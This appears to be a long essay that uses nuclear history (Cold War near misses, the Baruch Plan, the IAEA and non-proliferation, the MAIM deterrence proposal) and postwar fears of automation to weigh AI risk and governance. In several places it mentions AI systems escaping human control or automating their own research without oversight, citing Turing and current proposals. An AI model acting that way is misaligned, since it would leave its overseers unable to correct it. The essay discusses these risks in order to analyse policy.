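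Historians agree that the submarine carried the nuclear torpedo and that the Americans forced it to surface, but they disagree about how close Savitsky came to firing. Orlov's story became widely known only in 2002, and Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the same mission, doubted it. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, firing and dropping flares, and he thought the captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack, dived and used the torpedo.

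The popular version, in which three officers had to agree and Arkhipov alone refused, is even less well supported. The submariners' recollections of their orders conflict, and the formal rule seems to have required permission from Moscow. Nor does anyone know whether a nuclear explosion at sea would have led to a general war. But even in the most cautious version, an exhausted crew had a nuclear weapon, no contact with their superiors and good reason to think that someone was attacking them.

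### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. He later said he had not been sure. Investigators concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

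Nobody seriously disputes that the false alarm happened, but people disagree about whether Petrov prevented a war, as his admirers often say. He had no authority to launch anything. Officers above him would have had to believe the warning, and political leaders would have had to order a strike. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that nobody could have made such a decision on data from a single system. Russia had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is reasonable, since ground radars would have shown no missiles arriving. But Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide, and some of them feared an American surprise attack at the time. Petrov probably prevented one of several steps that would have been needed for a Soviet strike.

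### Why there was no war

Mueller's explanation is that neither side wanted a major war, with or without nuclear weapons. In a scholarly roundtable, he said there was "in essence nothing for the weapons to deter". The leaders of 1945 had just lived through a war that killed about 50 million people. The United States and the Soviet Union had both emerged dominant in their own spheres and had little to gain from another war. Soviet doctrine favoured revolution and subversion over conquest. Stalin also knew how much American industry could produce, because the United States had sent him 409,526 trucks. Mueller compares adding nuclear weapons to moving a window from the fifth storey to the fiftieth, which changes little because people who find life even minimally satisfying are already deterred from jumping at the fifth.

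Two men who knew Soviet policy well support the view that nuclear weapons were not needed to prevent a major war. George Kennan, who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, never believed that Soviet leaders wanted to overrun western Europe. Georgy Kornienko, a Soviet diplomat since 1947, said he was "absolutely sure" that they would not have started a major war even in a world without nuclear weapons. But both men lived in a world with nuclear weapons, so they could only offer opinions about what would have happened without them.

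Most strategists credited nuclear deterrence with preventing war: each side held back because it knew the other could destroy it. Deterrence explains caution in a crisis at least as well as Mueller's account does, and it is hard to tell which is right because both predict peace. But deterrence carries a risk that Mueller's explanation doesn't, because it requires forces ready to fire at short notice. Those forces made the alarm in Petrov's bunker dangerous.

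A third explanation is arms control. The Montreal Review's *Nuclear Counterintuition Risk Reduction During the Cold War* describes the agreements as "self-interested self-restraint" between governments that still disagreed about much else. But the large cuts came too late to explain most of the peace. Mueller points out that by 1991, when the political conflict was over, the superpowers had not reduced their arsenals much. He infers that weapons are a symptom of hostility, not its cause. Earlier measures, such as the test ban and the hotline between Washington and Moscow, might still have helped.

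Luck is another explanation for why these forecasts have not come true. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and false warnings in the American nuclear forces and concluded that the forces were more dangerous than their good record suggested. Safety devices sometimes created the danger. On 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

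Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argues that scholars and officials give control too much credit for getting through past nuclear crises. In some crises the outcome depended on things nobody controlled, or on a failure of the controls, such as an officer not following procedure. People who overlook this become overconfident about managing the next crisis.

Mueller's argument is fairly strong against the idea that either superpower was about to start a third world war on purpose, but much weaker against the possibility of an accidental one. Savitsky may have believed that war had already begun, and he was not considering whether it would benefit the Soviet Union. The near misses do not show that war was likely, since something stopped it each time. A false alarm poses little danger if the checks against it are reliable, but the 1962 case cannot establish whether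 they were or whether the world was lucky that Arkhipov happened to be on Savitsky's submarine.

### What 81 quiet years can prove

Mueller wrote in 2018 that either "we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated". A short calculation shows that the risk could have been serious without our survival requiring extraordinary luck.

The rule for repeated gambles with AI also applies to nuclear war. If the chance of nuclear war is *p* every year, the chance of avoiding it for the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is (1 − *p*)⁸¹.

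| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 1 percent, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 44 percent. At the same yearly risk, the chance of a nuclear war in the next 81 years would be about 56 percent. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis when it gives less than a 5 percent chance of what they observed. By that standard, the record alone can't exclude a yearly risk of about 3.6 percent.

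The record refutes the boldest forecasts. If Snow's "certainty" of explosions within ten years means a probability of at least 95 percent, it implies a yearly risk of at least about 26 percent, and so long a period without such an explosion would then be very unlikely. The record is much less useful for distinguishing between the smaller risks that sensible people argue about. Someone who initially thought yearly risks of 0.1 and 1 percent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by about two to one, which gives little reason to stop worrying.

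The yearly figure is an average, since the risk was far higher in October 1962 than in most of the 1990s. Counting incidents instead of years gives a similar result. If there had been ten crises as serious as the B-59 incident, each with a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been 35 percent. Nina Tannenwald, a scholar of the taboo against using nuclear weapons, made roughly this argument in reply to Mueller in *Foreign Affairs*, where she compared relying on the record to playing Russian roulette.

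### Only survivors can look back

Learning from survival is also difficult because of the observer selection effect, a bias that arises when only survivors can look back and count disasters. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone who examines the record will find no such war, however high the risk was. They would see the same record whether the yearly risk was 0.1 percent or 10 percent, so on this view the record can't help them choose between the two.

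The effect depends on how many people the disaster would leave alive. An accidental explosion of one bomb, or a war like the one Snow feared, would leave billions of people to write about it, so the absence of such events since 1945 is ordinary evidence and the table above applies in full. A full-scale war between the superpowers falls between these cases and extinction. If such a war would have halved the number of people alive today, and the yearly risk was 1 percent, then 44 percent of many possible histories would have passed without one, but 61 percent of the people looking back would live in those histories. People looking back would therefore tend to underestimate the risk, though the absence of a war would still be some evidence that the risk was low.

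Philosophers disagree about whether survival is evidence of safety when the alternative was extinction. The Canadian philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds himself alive. Although the man couldn't have observed his own death, he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, surviving a risk of extinction may be some evidence of safety. Near misses avoid much of this problem because they leave witnesses, which is another reason to study them closely.

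### Mueller on AI

Mueller applied his argument to AI on 18 September 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller 2026), which begins with the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. He does not name a source, but the figure was in the news. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had just put the chance above 10 percent. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

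Mueller answers by listing people whose predictions failed, from the 1930s through Morgenthau and Schell. He writes that when the Cold War ended, alarmists turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were finally "left with AI".

Mueller's history misdescribes Baldwin's line about European civilisation. It calls Baldwin "the British prime minister", an office he did not hold in 1932, and connects the line with chemical weapons, when Baldwin had bombing in mind. The armies of the next war hardly used chemical weapons, as Mueller notes, but they used bombing on an enormous scale. Baldwin was still wrong about civilisation, but Mueller's mistake makes his fear look less justified than it was.

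The list also leaves out confident predictions of peace that failed disastrously, which Mueller himself documented in 1995. The appendix to *Quiet Cataclysm* quotes David Starr Jordan, the American educator, who wrote in 1913 that the great war of Europe would never come, and the journalist Henry Noel Brailsford, who believed in 1914 that the six great powers would fight no more wars. A list of only failed warnings cannot show how often warnings fail.

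To explain why nuclear war was avoided, Mueller quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial's claim that human society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". In 2018 he also granted that a healthy appreciation of nuclear dangers had led to better safety practices. Both points come close to describing an averted danger. They are hard to reconcile with ridiculing the people who raised the alarm, since a society has no reason to restrain a danger that nobody has warned it about. His older argument, that leaders did not want a major war, is stronger, but it does not apply well to AI, because the fear of losing control of an AI system does not depend on anybody wanting a catastrophe.

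Mueller's last complaint is that the new alarmists are "more cagey" than Morgenthau, because if humanity is still here in ten years, they can say that they were 90 percent right. Surviving one decade would indeed hardly test such a forecast. Someone who had thought a 10 percent risk and no risk equally likely would afterwards favour no risk by only ten to nine. That is a reason to judge the forecast by the arguments for it, and surviving the decade would do almost as little to prove Mueller right. Any extinction forecast whose deadline people live to see will have failed, whether or not the risk was real. This doesn't excuse most of the forecasters on Mueller's list, because the wars they predicted would have left plenty of people to confirm them.

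## Nuclear treaties and agencies as models for AI

Nuclear history may be more useful as a source of policies for AI than as a guide to how likely an AI catastrophe is, which it can't settle. It contains a long record of what governments have tried since 1945 in response to a technology that frightened them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as a guiding example for AI, and Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have made similar comparisons. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, report both views and reject the analogy.

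### What 43 works take from nuclear history

To find out what people use the comparison for, Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that are mainly about AI risk or governance, discuss a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The 43 works she selected deal with four problems: how to handle a powerful technology in its first years, how rival states should behave towards each other, which international institutions to build, and how a government should regulate safety at home.

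Many of these works warn against copying any single nuclear institution, but Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is still useful. It gives people concepts, such as deterrence, for describing a rivalry over AI and how it differs from the nuclear one. It helps them avoid policies that failed. It also makes radical proposals respectable, because an American government once offered to hand its atomic bombs to an international authority.

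The review is weak evidence that the comparison is worth making, because a search for works that draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find people who think there are lessons to draw. Hatz also doesn't count how many of the 43 works use the comparison in each way. A warning from history is only as reliable as the explanation of what went wrong, and in the most famous case that explanation is still hard to establish.

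### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and some of its senior officials were seriously considering giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its account in 1944, when the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to negotiate international control of atomic energy with the Soviet Union. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, a senior American science official, proposed a series of stages ending with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, helped by expert advisers led by Oppenheimer, completed a more detailed plan in March 1946, and the official American offer grew out of it. The advisers thought inspections alone could not stop a state from cheating, so they proposed that a United Nations authority own every uranium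 mine and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the advisers wrongly believed nobody could use in a weapon.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, made the plan tougher. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005).

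1. An international survey would establish what nuclear resources the Soviet Union had.
2. The new authority would take over activities that threatened world security, and license or inspect the rest. Private companies could go on mining and refining uranium.
3. The United States would give up its bombs late in the process, once the controls were working.
4. Any country that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it.

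The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps as well as to losing its veto. It would have had to reveal secrets while the Americans kept their bombs, and the Americans could have walked out halfway, having given up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a "hidden U.S. veto". Five days after Baruch's speech the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The Americans found this unacceptable because they would have disarmed first. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

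In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead. This is sensible advice, but the case doesn't show that fairer terms would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two powers' interests conflicted around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda.

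Zaidi and Dafoe are more impressed by how far the idea got. The destruction of two cities at the end of a terrible war led officials to consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive. Even James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, came to support cooperation for a while, after finding that the bomb gave him no advantage in bargaining with Moscow. Governments may have to decide about AI without a comparable shock. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that this is a single episode, and that one large accident of history could have changed its course.

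### The treaty and the inspectors

Governments later settled for much less than Baruch had offered. They founded the IAEA in 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. Under the treaty's bargain, the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament and not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

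The inspections resemble an audit. Each government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the declaration against the plant's records, measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. They estimate that a first bomb would need roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. They aim to notice a loss of that size before anyone could turn it into a weapon, which for the most dangerous material means within about a month. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone.

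Inspectors who check only declared material can miss a secret programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found a large nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had hidden from them. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take environmental samples. Other gaps remain because India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

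Even so, in 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. That danger seems to have been averted. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, but so do alliances, since a country under American protection had less need for its own bomb. In *AI for Peace*, Roberts (2019) thinks the system made the world safer and wants the United States to use its lessons to build a framework for military AI.

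Agreement on AI may be harder to reach. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe write that more nuclear weapons add little to a country's strength once it is sure it could retaliate after an attack. The five powers could therefore bar others from getting the weapons without giving up anything they badly needed. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, so a country that accepted a limit would be giving up more.

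In RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich warns against treating the nuclear system as a blueprint. She points out that governments adopted the controls they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

### Uranium, chips and model weights

Nuclear inspections are possible because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and difficult to make. People looking for an equivalent in AI usually choose the advanced chips used to train large models. They could instead try to control a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because nobody can run the model without them.

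| | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Model weights and other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radioactive, and production leaves traces | A single chip is easy to hide, but a large data centre needs a lot of power and gives off heat | Very hard to find once someone has a copy |
| Copying | Impossible: every kilogram takes mining and processing | Very hard: few factories can make them | Quick and nearly free |
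| Ownership | Governments, or companies under strict licence | Mostly private companies | Mostly private companies, some of which publish their models |

The most serious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so there is no gap in the owner's stock as there would be after a theft of plutonium.

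Among the works Hatz reviews, the leading case for controlling chips comes from Sastry and colleagues. They accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that a leaked model could get around controls on hardware. They borrow the idea of controlling an essential input, but don't assume that the IAEA's procedures would work. Baker, whose study Hatz also reviews, is fairly hopeful that inspectors could make the problem no harder than those they have handled in nuclear arms control, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the necessary methods in time.

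An inspector who knew where the chips were would still not know what a model can do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this problem with one under a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. There is no such test for whether an AI system is dangerous, and research into the inner workings of models has not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

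The amount of computing power worth inspecting also falls over time, whereas a bomb needs about as much plutonium as it did in 1970. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model on fewer chips. If the computing needed halved every year, a limit that was right today would be 32 times too high in five years. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, therefore concludes that a nuclear-style system may suit AI that is very dangerous, takes substantial resources to build and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to get, he considers the rules for genetic engineering a better model.

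### Electricity as the better comparison

Some critics think it is a mistake to use any weapon as the model for AI. Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI comes in degrees. AI is also a general-purpose technology, useful across the whole economy like electricity or computers, so preventing its spread would prevent most of the benefits too.

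The economist Amar Bhidé has argued that people who equate the threat of AI with nuclear annihilation ignore how gradually technology develops, through the work of many people in many places. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar argument at greater length. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Adoption is usually slow. Factory owners had electric motors by the end of the nineteenth century, but gained little from them for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods. If AI follows the same course, societies will have time to notice harms and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may have the technology, partly because restrictions concentrate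 it in a few hands.

The argument is persuasive about jobs, schools and hospitals, where harm grows with use. It is much weaker for dangers that don't depend on wide adoption. One group could use a model for a devastating cyberattack before most offices had adopted it. Companies that build AI can also adopt their own products at once, and those products, unlike electric motors, may help design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most of the leading developers plan to have AI systems carry out AI research without human help, which could make progress much faster.

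In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Masoud Makrehchi expects the ordinary effects of AI to resemble those of the Industrial Revolution, and its worst outcomes to resemble those of nuclear technology, in that they would be global and irreversible. But AI spreads faster and more cheaply, and he doubts that treaties negotiated at the usual pace could keep up. To tell whether the slower industrial pattern is breaking down, he proposes checking whether AI systems are materially improving their own training without human oversight.

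People who favour the electricity comparison can still learn from nuclear power stations. Hatz's fourth group of works covers domestic regulation. Some researchers in this group propose risk limits for AI developers like those that reactor builders must meet. Others look at nuclear liability law, which typically makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps what it must pay and requires insurance. Hatz finds this group quite optimistic. One advantage of such rules is that a government can adopt them without a rival's consent.

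### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most widely debated proposal to borrow from nuclear strategy deals mainly with rivalry. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the basis of Cold War nuclear deterrence.

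MAIM concerns superintelligence, which a government might use to dominate every other country or might lose control of. Either outcome threatens its rivals, so they would try to disable the project, starting with covert interference in model training and moving on, if necessary, to open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. If every government expects this, none should attempt such a project. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the threat more predictable by discussing which activities would provoke sabotage, agreeing on ways to check each other's data centres, and building those centres away from cities.

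Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that the comparison with mutual destruction is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. They consider American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme a closer parallel. But such efforts don't always succeed. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its weapons programme in secret, and inspectors discovered this effort ten years later.

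Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a government has little to lose by trying, because it loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it. Let *V* be the value of succeeding, *p* the chance that rivals stop the attempt, and *D* any further damage they do. Trying is then worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD*, compared with zero for stopping. In a nuclear war, *D* is the destruction of the country. Under MAIM, *D* may be close to zero, so even a small chance of success would make trying worthwhile. If rivals would stop nine attempts in ten, *D* would still have to exceed a ninth of *V* for the threat to deter a government.

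Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without preventing every attempt. A government that has to protect its data centres has less to spend on research, and one that ignores repeated warnings reveals its intentions. They also expect the threat to grow as sabotage escalates. But deterrence then depends on the most violent options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) generally favours deterrence, yet warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

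It may also be hard to know when to act, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far fewer of both than its American competitors' models. A government might attack a rival that was only buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, or fail to act because it had missed a better algorithm. It would also be hard for the rival to tell whether spies were monitoring its project or trying to copy it.

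Several critics think MAIM lacks a clear limit. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* compares the proposal with the usual conditions for deterrence, which include a clearly communicated limit and a credible threat, and concludes that it doesn't yet meet them. Wildeford and Delaney also stress how unclear the rules would be in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a limit, fully automated AI research, and that deterrence often works without precise limits. For example, no country has tested how destructive a cyberattack on the United States would have to be before it used nuclear weapons. But a power cut caused by such an attack would be visible, whereas AI may take over research gradually inside a company, with no particular day on which the work becomes fully automated.

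Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that most of these dangers come from a race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM. Governments may well consider sabotage anyway. MAIM adds measures that would make sabotage more predictable, and the most important of them, mutual inspection, requires much of the same trust and technology as an ordinary treaty.

### Proposals from 2026

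Frelinger and RAND's Karl Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They worry that governments will have a reason to race or attack if they believe the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient to help deter conflict without interrupting American progress. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

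This conflicts with MAIM, which works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Both sides can find support in nuclear history. The superpowers protected their missiles so that they could always retaliate, but in 1972 they agreed to strict limits on defending their cities, so that each remained exposed to the other. Cold War history can't be used to decide whether data centres should be treated like the missiles or like the cities, because that depends on facts about AI.

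In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks*, the findings of a roundtable it held in February. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to take a leading role in arms control for military AI because diplomats lack the technical tools. They concede that it may be too early for a treaty, since governments are still deciding how to use the technology. In the meantime they recommend confidence-building measures, another Cold War practice, in which rivals share information about what they are doing without agreeing to limits.

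The system of nuclear treaties and agencies has itself weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026.

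## Electronic brains and automation, 1945 to 1966

The first electronic computers and the atomic bomb both came out of the Second World War, and journalists soon compared them. In *You're Not Very Smart After All* (The Saturday Evening Post, 1950), John Kobler wrote that the new machines had more power for good or evil than nuclear fission. Some people feared that computers would take control, and others that they would replace workers.

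### The "electronic brain" in the newspapers

On 4 November 1946 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, used the headline "An 'Electronic Brain'" for a speech by Lord Mountbatten, a British admiral, to radio engineers in London. Mountbatten said an existing machine could calculate a missile's path in four seconds, while a mathematician needed ten days. He expected later machines to exercise choice and judgment, and spoke of a "revolution of the mind". He worried about scientists who disclaimed responsibility for the results of their inventions.

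Five days later the Surrey Comet, a local paper quoted in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, described "Britain's new electronic brain", which the mathematician Alan Turing was designing nearby. On 15 July 1949 a columnist in The Spectator joked that a faulty valve might lead an engineer to build a bridge 458,763 miles too long, but was alarmed by talk in America of applying the machines to words. In January 1950 *Time* showed a computer in naval uniform on its cover. History of Information's *Artzybasheff Anthropomorphizes the Harvard Mark III* gives the caption as "Can Man Build a Superman?"

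These reports are proud, amused or uneasy in tone, but much milder than the quotations that now circulate. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column on an Irish technology site, quotes newspapers of the 1940s as warning that "the controlled monster" would become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". *Mocking AI Panic* quotes the same phrases. Neither names the newspapers, so the quotations are poor evidence of how common the fear was.

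Turing took the possibility seriously. In 1951 he said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should then expect them to take control. In his BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), he contrasted this danger with being outcompeted by a pig or a rat. He said that nobody worries about pigs, because their intelligence has hardly increased, but that the danger from machines was much closer, though perhaps centuries away, and was "certainly something which can give us anxiety". The Irish column instead describes him as using the comparison to laugh off the danger.

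### The fear of mass unemployment

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, predicted a "second industrial revolution" that would devalue the human brain as the first had devalued the human arm. TIME reported in January 1950 that many of his colleagues accused him of sensationalism. TIME's *Come the Revolution* described a dinner for managers at around that time, where the public administration expert Luther Gulick estimated that intelligent machines would replace 7.5 million American workers within ten years.

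Rising unemployment made such forecasts more believable. The rate was about 3 percent at the end of the Korean War in 1953, but each recovery after that left it higher than the one before. It averaged 5.5 percent in 1960 and 6.7 percent in 1961. Computers were spreading at the same time. TIME's *The Computer in Society* (2013) puts the number in use by the early 1960s at more than 22,000, up from about 100.

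The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued in a memorandum to President Johnson, dated 22 March 1964, that the existing economic system could not cope. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The committee's members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the writer Michael Harrington.

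The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution argued that, with cybernation, machines could soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. It reasoned that because most people can buy goods only if they have a job, workers replaced by machines would buy less, and the fall in spending would cost other people their jobs. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee every person and family an adequate income, whether or not they worked.

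As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year since 1960, faster than before. Official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent, and the committee thought more than 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count, which left out many who had stopped looking. It also reported that private industry, through its own efforts, had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs between 1957 and 1962.

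Life magazine called the committee "far-out thinkers", but the government shared some of its worries. The memorandum quotes Willard Wirtz, Johnson's labour secretary, warning of a "human slag heap" of people shut out of the economy. On 9 March, two weeks before the memorandum, Johnson had asked Congress for a commission on automation (Johnson, 1964, *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*), so the memorandum can't have prompted his request.

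### What the commission found

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. According to The New York Review of Books, its purpose was to "exorcise the specter of technological unemployment", and only two of its fourteen members were economists. The others included the union leader Walter Reuther and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. The commission published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966.

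The commission's explanation of unemployment relies on simple arithmetic. If workers produce more per hour, the country needs fewer of them to make the same amount. If the labour force grows, more people need jobs. Unemployment therefore falls only when

growth in output > growth in productivity + growth in the labour force − decline in working hours.

The commission expected that in the following years productivity would grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent. Working hours had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4 percent a year. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment from rising.

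Between 1953 and 1960 output grew by only 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have prevented the rise in unemployment. After 1960 growth averaged slightly over 4.5 percent, helped by tax cuts and government spending, and unemployment fell from 5.6 percent to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965, even as productivity kept rising. If machines had made millions of people unemployable, extra spending should not have put so many of them back to work. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the high unemployment on passive government policy.

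Unemployment had fallen to 3.8 percent by the month the report appeared, according to Conversable Economist (2014). It averaged 3.5 percent in 1969, down from 5.5 percent in 1960. The Vietnam War accounts for some of the later improvement, since it raised military spending and took young men out of the labour market. Hidden unemployment does not make the memorandum's forecast correct, because the share of adults working or looking for work rose slightly between 1960 and 1969, as more women took jobs.

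The forecast of mass unemployment was a false alarm, at least for that decade. It is hard to credit the committee's warning with averting the danger, because Johnson had signed the main tax cut in February 1964, before the committee wrote to him, and Congress never adopted a guaranteed income. But the commission did not conclude that the economy would adjust unaided. It thought the growth required was unprecedented in American history, and recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could find no other work. Reuther and four other members complained that the report still lacked urgency.

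### Which workers lost

Some occupations lost many jobs even though average unemployment was low. Total employment rose by 21.7 percent between 1947 and 1965, but the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Tractors, harvesters and chemicals raised farm productivity by 5.7 percent a year, while farm output grew by only 1.4 percent. Coal mining lost 46 percent of its jobs in the seven years to 1954, which devastated Appalachian towns that had no other employer. Factories also had 700,000 fewer production and maintenance jobs than at the end of the Korean War.

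Black workers were hit especially hard. Many left farms in the South for cities just as factories were cutting the less skilled jobs open to them, and employers discriminated against them in hiring for other jobs. The memorandum predicted that black unemployment would not drop substantially, but the rate for non-white workers fell from nearly 10 percent in 1964 to 6.4 percent in 1969. That was still twice the white rate, the same ratio the memorandum had reported in 1964.

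The commission thought people with little schooling suffered most because they were at the "back of the line" for jobs, so they were the last to benefit when demand recovered. On this view, faster economic growth would help them sooner than education could, though it would not bring back jobs at a closed mine.

### Wiener's warning about purposes

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, made an argument that did not depend on what happened to employment. He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. An IBM checkers (draughts) program examined past games and changed how much weight it gave to different features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

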